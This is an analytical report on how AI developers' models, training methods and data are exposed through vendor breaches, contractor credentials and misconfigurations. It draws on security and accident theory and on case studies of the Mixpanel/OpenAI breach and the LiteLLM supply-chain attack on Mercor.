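# Vendor breaches, contractor credentials and misconfigurations in AI lab security

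## What AI developers protect and who has access to it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold models, research and customer records that rivals, criminals and foreign governments want. They protect these mostly with technical safeguards, meaning controls built into systems, such as access checks, encryption, isolated networks, misuse filters and monitoring. In many of the publicly known security failures, outsiders got in without defeating these controls. They went through another company that held the developer's data, used a legitimately issued login, or found a system left open by mistake.

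### The assets

An AI developer's most valuable asset is the model itself, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine everything the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they are the product of all the expensive steps before them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit, which the weights may reveal) and some computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. These prices are old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running one is why weights come first on lists of what to protect.

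Possessing a model's weights is very different from using the model. An ordinary customer types into a chat window or has a program send requests through an API (application programming interface, which lets other programs use a service). The model runs on the developer's servers, and only its answer comes back. The developer can filter requests, record them and close the account. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters or records, and the developer can't take the copy back. Unauthorised use is therefore serious but usually revocable, while theft of the weights is permanent. Distillation blurs this distinction a little, because it lets a rival who sends enough questions train an imitation of the model on the answers.

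Even an outsider who can only use an unreleased model gains abilities that the public, including the people who defend other companies' software, has not yet had time to prepare for. Some versions used internally also lack the misuse filters that apply to customers.

Training methods are also worth stealing. Better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study of weights. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while stolen methods make it possible to build many, but only for someone who already has the chips, data and engineers. Methods are also far harder to protect, because a good training trick can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, whereas the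 weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and may attract notice.

The remaining assets matter partly because they lead to others. Source code contains the developer's methods in working form and shows how its systems are organized. Much training data comes from the public web, but the portion that hired specialists write shows what a developer is trying to teach its next model. Customer data includes private conversations and business records, and even a list of names and email addresses helps a fraudster write a convincing message to the people on it. Credentials, such as passwords, keys and login sessions, let a user or program prove to a system that it may enter, and their value depends on what they give access to.

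### The outside parties

Every AI developer relies on vendors (outside companies that supply it with software, data, testing, computing or other services), and most of them need access to something it protects. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, last updated in July 2026, names 19 vendors that may handle its business customers' data. Six of them supply cloud computing, including Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Others store data in bulk, answer customers' support requests or review content that OpenAI's models have flagged. Okta runs login checks, so OpenAI relies partly on a vendor for even a basic safeguard. Anthropic also uses several cloud companies to process customer data.

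Cloud companies are the hardest to do without, since a model that serves millions of people needs more data centres than most developers own. Some also host models and sell access to their own customers, which puts the weights on machines that another company runs. Analytics firms hold less, but they may receive names, email addresses and rough locations in order to count who visits a website and what visitors click. Makers of ordinary business software can hold much more than their role suggests, because a chat tool, a shared notebook or a code-storage service contains whatever staff put there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list Slack, GitHub and Notion among the vendors relevant to the theft of training methods.

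Access can also extend to companies that a developer's vendors hire, which the developer may never have dealt with directly. OpenAI's data terms for its vendors, for example, provide for third parties that the vendor engages and that "will have access to OpenAI Data".

Data-labelling firms bring in the most people. They recruit specialists to write example answers and grade a model's work. These specialists usually work for the developer as contractors, often through a vendor. Surge AI, Turing and Mercor are the large firms named in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). They include lawyers, doctors and cooks, and some of them write the scoring guides that the developer uses to train a model and then to evaluate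 it. Advisor Perspectives reports that they sign strict non-disclosure agreements, which is understandable because a set of scoring guides would show a competitor which skills a developer is working on and how it defines success. The competitor may be a client of the same firm. Mercor sells to many AI companies and is also seeking Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

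Outside evaluators are fewer, but their access goes deeper. These organisations test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, and developers want them because an internal team under commercial pressure can miss things, and because outsiders are more likely to believe an independent result. METR measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that the British defence think tank RUSI published with Google's support, sort evaluators' access into three levels:

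| Level | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read the answers, with basic documentation |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each output word, and train the model further on chosen examples |
| White-box | Inspect everything, including weights, training data and design documents |

Each increase in an evaluator's access makes the test more reliable and a leak more damaging. Even at the lowest level, an evaluator may have more access than a paying customer, because testing what a model could do often requires a version without its safety measures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to provide such versions where appropriate. Nobody has settled how much access is enough. Hurel and colleagues report that because developers worry about leaks, they tend to give less access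 than evaluators say they need.

Early-access partners are customers, often software or security companies, that receive a model before its release to try it on their own products. This gives the developer realistic feedback and the partner a head start, but it also gives an unknown number of the partner's employees access to an unreleased model.

AI developers build on hundreds of open-source packages, which are freely shared code looked after by maintainers, sometimes as unpaid volunteers. Maintainers have no password to an AI developer's systems, but their updates run inside those systems and can read much of what is there. An attacker who slips harmful code into such an update is carrying out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they already trust.

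### How the basic safeguards work

When a user logs in, the server checks the name and password against its records. If they match, the server sends the browser a session token, a long random string that the browser attaches to every later request so that the user does not have to type the password again. While the token is valid, someone who copies it can continue the session without knowing the password.

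Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key. It stops a thief who has only the password. It does much less against a thief who has the session token, because the server issued that token after both proofs had succeeded.

An API key is a secret string, similar to a password, that a program sends with each request so the server can identify its account. There is usually no second check, because programs often run with nobody present to complete one, so anyone who has the key can use it. Programmers have to store the key where the program can find it, and they sometimes leave it in the code itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 saved code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected secret of this kind.

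Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access required for its task, which limits the damage when a credential is leaked or stolen. For example, a contractor who grades answers about tax law can open only the tax questions. Hurel and colleagues pair this rule with time limits, so that access ends when the work does. The rule is tedious to maintain because tasks change weekly and somebody has to adjust the permissions each time.

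Network isolation limits which connections a computer can make, including to the internet, regardless of who is using it. Developers rely on it for evaluation environments, the computers and networks in which they or their vendors test a model's abilities, often with its misuse safeguards off. Complete isolation is rare because a test may need to download a software package or report its results. Engineers therefore allow certain connections and block the rest, and how well the isolation works depends on which ones they allow.

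All of these controls check a request against a record, such as a stored password or a list of permitted connections. They cannot detect when that record no longer matches what the developer wants.

### The three routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal training methods, from bribery to armed break-ins. This report covers three routes, vendor breaches, contractor credentials and misconfigurations, which overlap with only a few of the 44. It illustrates them with an invented developer, Northgate.

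In a **vendor breach**, the attacker breaks into an outside company and steals what it holds for the developer, or uses the company's access to reach the developer's own systems. Suppose Northgate passes its customers' support requests to a help-desk vendor. An attacker tricks one of the vendor's employees into revealing a password and copies 200,000 requests. Northgate encrypts its own databases, checks every login and watches its network for large transfers, but these defenses neither stop nor detect the theft, because the data go from the vendor's server to the attacker's without passing through Northgate's. Northgate finds out when the vendor tells it, or when the requests turn up for sale.

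When a credential is misused, the developer's own system lets the intruder in because the credential is genuine. Northgate gives a contractor at a testing firm an API key for an unreleased model. The contractor's project ends in March, but the key keeps working, and in May the contractor shares it with some friends. The access check accepts the key because it is still valid. Monitoring might have caught a sudden change in behaviour, but the contractor's job was to send the model strange requests at odd hours, and the friends do much the same.

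A **misconfiguration** is a setting that leaves a system more open than its owners intend, with no flaw in the software itself. A Northgate engineer puts draft announcements in an online folder and doesn't notice that new folders there are public by default. A stranger who guesses the address can read the drafts. The access check works as configured, but its settings require no credentials, so the log shows an ordinary successful download. Hurel and colleagues class accidental exposure as a failure without an adversary, although an adversary may take advantage of it later.

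Real cases often combine vendor breaches, misused contractor credentials and misconfigurations. For example, a vendor's employee may leave a key in a public folder, and an intruder may then use it to enter the developer's systems. Identifying the first failure shows where a different decision would have prevented the rest.

### What "human factors" means

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists in AI and security which kinds of attacker could carry out each kind of theft. The panel considered exposed credentials, misconfigurations and software supply-chain attacks feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, a single person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000. The researchers attribute this mainly to "human and process failures" on the defender's side. The experts judged how easy it would be to steal training methods, not how often such attacks happen.

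Human factors include individual misconduct and mistakes, but also the choices, habits and divisions of responsibility around them. Northgate's contractor behaved badly and its engineer overlooked a setting. But someone had also decided that the help-desk vendor could keep old support requests indefinitely, and someone had issued the contractor's key without an expiry date, perhaps because the last one had expired in the middle of a test and delayed everyone. When the project ended in March, the testing firm assumed that Northgate would cancel the key, while Northgate was waiting for the testing firm to report that the contractor had left.

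## Why sound safeguards fail through people and vendors

At Northgate, a contractor's key kept working because two organisations each expected the other to cancel it. Computer scientists, psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied such failures since the 1970s. They developed their theories for shared computers, power stations, cockpits and cash machines, so applying them to AI developers takes some inference.

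### Rules that do not fit the work

Least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which listed eight principles for designing secure computers. They were thinking chiefly of accidents and errors, not stolen credentials. Narrow permissions also help after an incident, because an investigator only has to check the few people who could have opened the affected file. Another of the eight principles, psychological acceptability, requires a protection to be easy enough that people use it correctly out of habit. It should also match their own idea of what they are protecting.

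In practice the two principles can conflict. If permissions are narrow, people are regularly locked out of something they need and have to ask for access and wait. A team with a deadline will be tempted to request broad access just in case, or to borrow a login from someone who already has it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also defined "propagation", in which someone who has access authorises someone else, as when a vendor brings in a subcontractor. Northgate's records may then show only the vendor's account, however many people use it, and the access check can't distinguish between them.

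In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) studied how people handle passwords. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from employees of one technology company, and held 30 interviews there and at a construction company. Half the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share may well be higher.

Much of this behaviour was a response to the rules. Organisations usually make staff change passwords often to limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. But people who had to invent a new password every month chose simpler ones, numbered them in sequence, or wrote them on notes. The technology company also required individual passwords for work that teams did together. Staff thought this senseless and shared them anyway, and Adams and Sasse warn that people who get round one rule can come to see all such rules as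 pointless. Staff at the construction company, by contrast, rejected a policy of group passwords for personal material such as email. They were exemplary with their own passwords, in a workplace where the threats were obvious.

The study relied on self-reports and didn't measure whether break-ins followed, so it is much better evidence of why people work around controls than of how much harm results. Its explanation seems to fit contractors particularly well. A contractor may have to manage logins for several clients and lose paid hours whenever an account isn't ready. Contractors may also know little about what they are handling. Adams and Sasse found that security departments told users as little as possible, and that users, left to guess, often rated customer databases and financial data as less sensitive than personnel files. An AI developer with secret projects has even more reason to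 tell contractors little.

### Weaknesses that wait

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) distinguished two approaches to mistakes. The person approach blames individuals for forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness. The system approach looks at the conditions in which people work and tries to build defences that prevent errors or soften their effects.

Reason pictured those defences as a row of Swiss cheese slices, with harm getting through when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, which are errors or violations by the people doing the work. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that design or management created earlier and that do no harm until another event exposes them. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, a review of such models, gives poor management decisions and flawed technological design as examples.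 Sharing the key was an active failure by Northgate's contractor. The missing expiry date was a latent condition that had existed since the key was issued.

Multiplying the miss rates of layered safeguards can overstate their protection, because the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. As an illustration, if four independent layers each miss one intrusion in ten, only one intrusion in 10,000 gets past all four. In Reason's model, the holes in the layers open and close at random, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) points out, and the model directs attention to chance instead of deliberate action. That suits a hospital, where nobody gives a patient the wrong drug on purpose. But an intruder looks for the holes and can come back until they line up. A thief who copies Northgate's data from a vendor's server bypasses all four of Northgate's layers.

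The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about layers. In *Accidents, Normal*, he argues that small failures in a complex system can interact in ways that no designer foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that it has little slack and one step quickly forces the next, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. He called the result a "normal accident" because the system's structure makes it inevitable, even if it is rare. His main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It took four failures, three of which had happened before, and the operators could have handled any one of them easily. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

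Perrow (2011) later applied the theory to software in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*. Companies were linking well-tested industrial control systems to ordinary office programs because the data was useful, and he argued that the small insecure part could compromise the much larger secure one. He recommended modular designs, in which a fault or an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. An AI developer does the opposite when it lets a vendor's tool read its chat, code and documents. Even a security product adds a connection, and Perrow cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that extra safety devices may do more harm than good in such systems.

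But an online folder left open to the public is a component failure, not a normal accident. Perrow reserved the latter term for unforeseeable interactions and thought that component failures, which are preventable, were far more common. He blamed component failures partly on pressure to produce. In his example, petrochemical companies hired outside firms to do their most dangerous maintenance. Those firms' workers were inexperienced and badly paid, and their deaths didn't appear in the industry's safety statistics. A breach at an AI developer's vendor can be missing from the developer's own record in the same way.

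### Who sees the weakness, who pays and who loses

The best-known example of the economic explanation is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, reports that the European banks grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, whereas American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean experiment, but a lack of technology or money can't easily explain why the European banks had more fraud. Anderson's general rule is to expect problems wherever the party able to protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails.

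Northgate and its help-desk vendor are in that position. The vendor knows which former employees still have accounts and whether staff use multi-factor authentication. Northgate mostly sees the vendor's answers to a questionnaire, and perhaps a certificate. Anderson explains the result using the economist George Akerlof's used-car market. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $3,000, the other half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer $2,000 at most. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, if Northgate can't tell a careful vendor from a careless one, it won't pay extra for care, and the careful vendor has to absorb the cost or lose the contract.

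Anderson found a problem with the certificates that ought to solve this. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the company seeking the certificate chooses and pays the evaluator, so it can shop around for an easy one. He adds that managers often buy from a big-name supplier whose product they know to be poor, since nobody is likely to fire them for it.

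The vendor also pays for the repair. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better login controls would cost it $200,000 a year and cut its yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 1%. A breach would cost the vendor $2 million in lost business, and cost Northgate and its customers $20 million. The controls would save the vendor an average of 4% of $2 million, or $80,000 a year. That is less than they cost, so even diligent, sensible managers could turn them down. Counting everyone's losses, the controls would save 4% of $22 million, or $880,000 a year, which is more than four times their cost.

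The economist Hal Varian worked out what happens when security depends on several parties at once. In the model that Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, sets out, party *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, which costs *cᵢ* per unit, and gains *vᵢ* if the system holds. Its expected payoff is

P(F) · *vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*

where P is the probability that the system holds and F combines everyone's efforts. F may be their sum, the largest of them or the smallest. If Northgate and its vendor hold copies of the same data, a thief only needs the worse-guarded copy, so the smallest effort counts. Varian calls this the weakest-link case. Neither party gains by guarding its copy better than the other does, and security settles at the level that suits whoever has the least to gain from each dollar of effort.

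Suppose the chance of success is P = 1 − e^(−F), where F is the lower of the two parties' efforts. Each unit of effort costs either party 1, and success is worth 100 to Northgate and 5 to the vendor. Acting alone, each party would raise its effort until the chance of failure fell to *c*/*v*, the unit cost of effort divided by the value of success. Northgate would therefore choose 99% reliability and the vendor 80%. Together they get 80%, however much Northgate is willing to spend on its own copy. Counting both parties' costs and benefits, the best level is about 98%. Adding parties makes matters worse if their costs differ, because each newcomer may be the new weakest link.

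Varian shows that making the vendor pay for any breach generally isn't enough in the weakest-link case. If the vendor compensates Northgate in full whatever the cause, Northgate has no reason to guard its own copy, and both copies need guarding. A negligence rule works better. A court sets a standard of care, and a party that falls below it pays for the other's loss. Varian's result assumes that the court can see how much care each side took, which Northgate couldn't see when it chose the vendor. A small vendor may also be unable to pay.

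Incentives don't explain everything. Banks bear most of the losses from online fraud, but Perrow notes that they tolerate them because online business has grown much faster than the losses. A vendor that gets most of its income from one AI developer also has plenty to lose from a breach. Like a vendor, the developer may not bear the full losses from a breach. If thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals, much of the damage would fall on people who had no contract with anyone involved.

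### Forty partners and one vendor

Even if every partner is fairly careful, the risks add up. Suppose that a developer gives 40 outside partners access to something sensitive, such as a restricted model before its release, and that each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. Both figures are illustrative. Each partner has a 98% chance of getting through the year safely. If their fortunes are independent, the chance that all 40 do so is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

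1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

The result depends heavily on the 2% yearly risk per partner. At 0.5% the result falls to 18%, and at 5% it rises to 87%. Differences between partners matter much less. If half have a risk of 1% and half 3%, the result is still about 55%.

The assumption that partners' risks are independent is more fragile. Suppose all 40 partners start using the same file-storage vendor, which has its own 2% yearly risk of a breach. The chance of at least one breach in a year rises only from 55% to 56%. But with separate risks, five or more partners would suffer breaches in the same year only about once in 850 years. With the shared vendor, there is a 2% chance every year that all 40 lose their files together.

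Sharing a vendor could also reduce the chance of any breach. If the vendor took over all storage and the partners had no separate risk left, that chance would drop to 2% a year, although a breach would then expose every partner. The average number of affected partners would stay at 0.8 a year. If a single leak of a file does nearly all the damage, a developer should prefer one well-guarded vendor to 40 separate chances of losing it. But if each partner holds different data, sharing a vendor replaces a series of small losses with a rare but very large one.

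Narrowing access instead limits what a breach exposes. Suppose a lab gives a file only to the four of its 40 partners that need it. The chance that some partner has a breach is still 55%, but the chance that the file gets out is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.

| Who can reach the file | Chance of a breach somewhere | Chance that the file gets out |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 partners, no shared vendor | 55% | 55% |
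| All 40 partners and the shared vendor | 56% | 56% |
| Four partners and the shared vendor | 56% | 10% |
| Four partners only | 56% | 8% |

In the last row the other partners still use the shared vendor, but this file isn't stored there. Ending access on time also helps: if 30 of the partners have finished their work and the developer closes their accounts, the chance of any breach among the partners who still have access falls to 18%. Neither measure requires the partners to become more careful, which is much of their appeal to a developer that can't see how careful the partners are.

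The risks are probably less independent than this example assumes, because an attacker who succeeds against one partner has reason to try the same trick on the others. The measured breach rates later in this report are a better guide than the 2% used here.

### Is "human error" a cause?

After a breach, someone usually asks who made the mistake. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks the inquiry often shouldn't stop there. In what he calls the old view, systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to them. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) defends the new view, in which an error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system and has to be explained before it can be used to explain anything else.

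Dekker's argument is largely about the effects of hindsight. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out scattered remarks and actions that seem to lead to it. They can list what people might have done differently, though that doesn't explain what they did. And they can nearly always find a broken rule, because practice departs from written procedure on ordinary days as well. Dekker also distinguishes available information from information a busy person would have noticed. Northgate's engineer could have read the folder's privacy setting, but that doesn't tell us whether anything on the screen would have led them to check it.

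Blaming people for an accident can completely hide design faults. When a military helicopter crashed in Scotland in 1994, killing 29 people, the official inquiry found the dead pilots grossly negligent. Dekker cites a newspaper report that the inquiry didn't seriously examine 160 reported cases of helicopter controls moving without a command.

The best evidence for Dekker's view comes from the Second World War. Crews of the B-17 bomber kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two switches were identical and sat side by side. He had a small rubber wheel fitted to one and a wedge to the other, and according to *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), these "pilot errors" virtually disappeared. The pilots were no more careful than before, so carelessness alone can hardly have caused the earlier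 crashes. *State of science* also reports that people commonly blame human failure for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry. Such figures are hard to interpret, because an investigator could have blamed every one of the B-17 crashes on either the pilot or the design.

The same objection applies to "vendor breach". The term describes where the failure happened, but readers can easily mistake it for an explanation of why. The developer may have sent far more data than the vendor needed.

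Individual decisions still matter, and a theory that blames the system for every failure is weak because no evidence could disprove it. Perrow, who did more than most to shift attention from operators to systems, concluded that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl were avoidable and that designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes. Latent conditions often begin as somebody's decision. Some conduct is also deliberate. One person whom Adams and Sasse interviewed used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong. A better password system might have stopped him, but the system's flaws don't explain why he did this when most of his colleagues hadn't considered that anyone might track them.

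Read and colleagues describe the dispute as unresolved after more than thirty years. Part of it is about terminology, but the right evidence can settle particular cases. The most useful evidence is a comparison with people who had the same access and didn't cause a breach. If 60 of Northgate's 200 contractors have shared a key, the arrangement makes sharing likely, but if only one has, that person's choices explain much more. Investigators rarely collect this evidence. Perrow complained that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they don't look at the plants that had A and B and no accident.

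Changing one thing at a time also helps locate the fault. If a developer replaces the contractor and the next one shares the key too, the fault probably lies in the arrangement. If the developer makes keys expire automatically and the leaks stop, that also suggests the arrangement was at fault, but the evidence is weaker because expiry would also stop someone acting in bad faith. Signs that a person knew the rule and hid what they were doing count against blaming the arrangement.

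Records from before a breach are better evidence of a design fault than judgements made after it. A chemical plant in West Virginia passed a government safety inspection shortly before a toxic leak, and afterwards the same agency called the plant an accident waiting to happen. If Northgate's managers turned down a request for expiry dates on keys in January, the record of that request would be much better evidence than a June report concluding that the keys should have had them. It also matters who wrote the June report, because a developer's own investigators may prefer to blame a contractor. The developer can then end one contract instead of rebuilding the way it grants access to everyone.

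## Cases in which a vendor was breached

Almost everything the public knows about recent vendor breaches comes from notices written by the companies involved, which have a strong incentive to describe their own breaches carefully. The notices are still useful because they give dates. Often two or three companies also describe the same break-in from different positions, so readers can check one account against another.

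### Mixpanel and OpenAI

Mixpanel sells software that records what visitors do on a website. OpenAI used it on the site where programmers manage their API accounts. Mixpanel's records could include a user's name, email address, rough location, browser, operating system, referring website, and account or organisation ID.

The attacker used "smishing", or phishing by text message, in which a text that seems to come from a colleague or a familiar service tricks someone into giving up a login. Mixpanel detected the campaign on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. It then ended all active sessions, replaced the credentials of affected accounts and reset every employee's password, so the attacker had probably obtained a working login or session token. The attack affected several Mixpanel customers, and the company gave no technical details of the intrusion,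 according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether multi-factor authentication was missing or the attacker got round it.

The attacker exported a set of user records. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the records did not include chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details or identity documents.

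Mixpanel noticed the theft, and OpenAI relied on Mixpanel to report it. OpenAI says Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November, while Mixpanel gives the date as 8 November. The dates may refer to different events, one to the text messages and the other to the export. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected records until 25 November, 16 days after the date OpenAI gives. OpenAI published its notice the next day. Until then, the attacker had a list of people to deceive, and those people had no warning. OpenAI could hardly have identified the affected users without the records, but it could have sent all users a general warning once it knew there was a problem.

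OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services and then stopped using it. It also began wider security reviews of its other vendors and raised its security requirements for all of them. It told users to expect convincing fake messages, but saw no need for them to change their passwords or API keys. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API site. OpenAI said it had notified them along with the other affected users.

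The direct harm seems small. But the list identified people who build software on OpenAI's models, and a fake billing notice that quotes the right organisation ID could persuade one of them to hand over an API key. OpenAI could have reduced this risk on its own, because counting visits doesn't require names or email addresses. If it had identified each user to Mixpanel only by a random number and kept the matching names itself, the thief would have had browser types and rough locations without knowing whose they were. OpenAI's staff would have found it somewhat less convenient to see which customers used which features.

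### LiteLLM and Mercor

Mercor, a data-labelling firm whose clients included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, held personal records of its specialists and material from its clients' projects. Intruders breached Mercor through a free software package, which they had compromised through a security scanner.

The scanner was Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. On 19 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP replaced versions of Trivy with malicious ones, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Four days later the attackers apparently used stolen credentials to tamper with KICS, another security tool, according to the network company Akamai (2026). Each theft gave the attackers credentials that let them reach the next target.

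One of Trivy's users was LiteLLM, a package that lets a program send requests to more than a hundred AI models in a single format. Programmers install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the public store from which they download it. LiteLLM's automated build system tested new code, scanned it with Trivy and published it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, who run LiteLLM, name three things that went wrong:

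- The build system didn't "pin" Trivy, meaning fix it at a known version, so it ran a malicious one.
- Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read whatever the publishing step needed.
- The publishing credentials were long-lived secrets stored in that environment.

Trivy needed none of those credentials to run its scans. All three weaknesses were latent conditions. The case also fits Sagan's point that extra safety devices can make a system less safe, since LiteLLM had added the scanner for security.

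On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload a malicious version of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, followed by another 13 minutes later. The malicious code was not in LiteLLM's public source code, so inspecting the source would not have revealed it. The malicious versions searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and API keys and sent them to a server the attackers controlled.

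Luck played a large part in the discovery. A bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machine of an engineer at the research company FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a plugin in the programming tool Cursor had installed LiteLLM automatically because the plugin depended on it. FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI, where it might have stayed much longer if the malware had been better written.

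The poisoned versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, according to PyPI, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before the first report arrived. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, a figure that many news reports repeat. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI runs the servers and breaks the time down into stages. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions before the quarantine. The number of victims was smaller, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

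PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time automatically fetched the newest version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected, because it pinned its packages to specific versions. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses any version younger than a set age, such as three days. It would have blocked both poisoned versions, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception.

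Sources also disagree about the date of the poisoned release. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March, while LiteLLM, FutureSearch, Akamai and Datadog Security Labs all give 24 March. The confusion probably arose because the same campaign hit Telnyx, a package for telephone services, on 27 March.

#### What happened at Mercor

The malware gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). PyPI had withdrawn the package within hours, but this did not revoke credentials the malware had already copied. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a window of up to six days. In the notice, issued three months after the breach, Mercor also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool". That description fits Trivy,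 so the company seems to have confused two tools in the attack chain.

Mercor was the first organisation to confirm publicly that the LiteLLM attack had led to a breach of its systems, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks. Mercor emailed its specialists in early April and sent the formal notice on 25 June, by which time it had confirmed that the intruder downloaded data. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports Mercor's finding that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million specialists had sensitive information affected. Mercor also found that employees' data was untouched and that the effect on clients was limited because many of them work on their own platforms.

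Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have far more data, about four terabytes in total, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had some real data, but they don't confirm the total. It is also unclear how the gang got the data, although security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$.

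The four-terabyte figure appears in several sources, but all of them probably trace back to Lapsus$, which was auctioning the data and had a reason to exaggerate. The Next Web presents the figure as something Mercor found, but takes the breakdown from court filings and the hackers. A complaint against Mercor gives the same volumes, and *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Hausfeld, notes that the complaint drew them from public reporting.

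Mercor's phrase "a very limited subset" could still mean tens of thousands of people. The Next Web reports that a class action filed on 1 April put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000, which would be under 1% of five million.

#### How the labs and courts responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and later ended it. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April.

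The labs worried most about their training methods. Mercor's records might have shown how a client selected data and instructed its labellers, and one intruder could have collected such material from several competing labs at once. Nolan described the reports of such losses as unconfirmed. Mercor's later statement about client platforms suggests that any losses were limited but does not rule them out. However, leaked Mercor information reportedly helped outsiders locate Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview. The next section covers that episode with the contractor cases.

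Within a week, at least five federal lawsuits accused Mercor of failing to protect contractors' data, according to *Five Lawsuits in One Week* (Ho, 2026), a lawyer's blog. Teiss reports that plaintiffs also alleged that Mercor monitored contractors and used interview recordings to train AI without adequate disclosure. Mercor denies the allegations.

#### The other victims

In August the security firm CloudSEK estimated that the LiteLLM attack had compromised more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and release programs. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that a second firm, Hudson Rock, supported the estimate after examining a file of stolen material. Cisco, Samsung and Amazon Web Services were among the organisations named.

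These figures measure stolen credentials, so an organisation on the list may never have had an intruder. The pipeline count is also more than three times the number of downloads PyPI recorded. This may be because companies copied one download to many pipelines, or because the stolen files include material from Trivy and the campaign's other targets.

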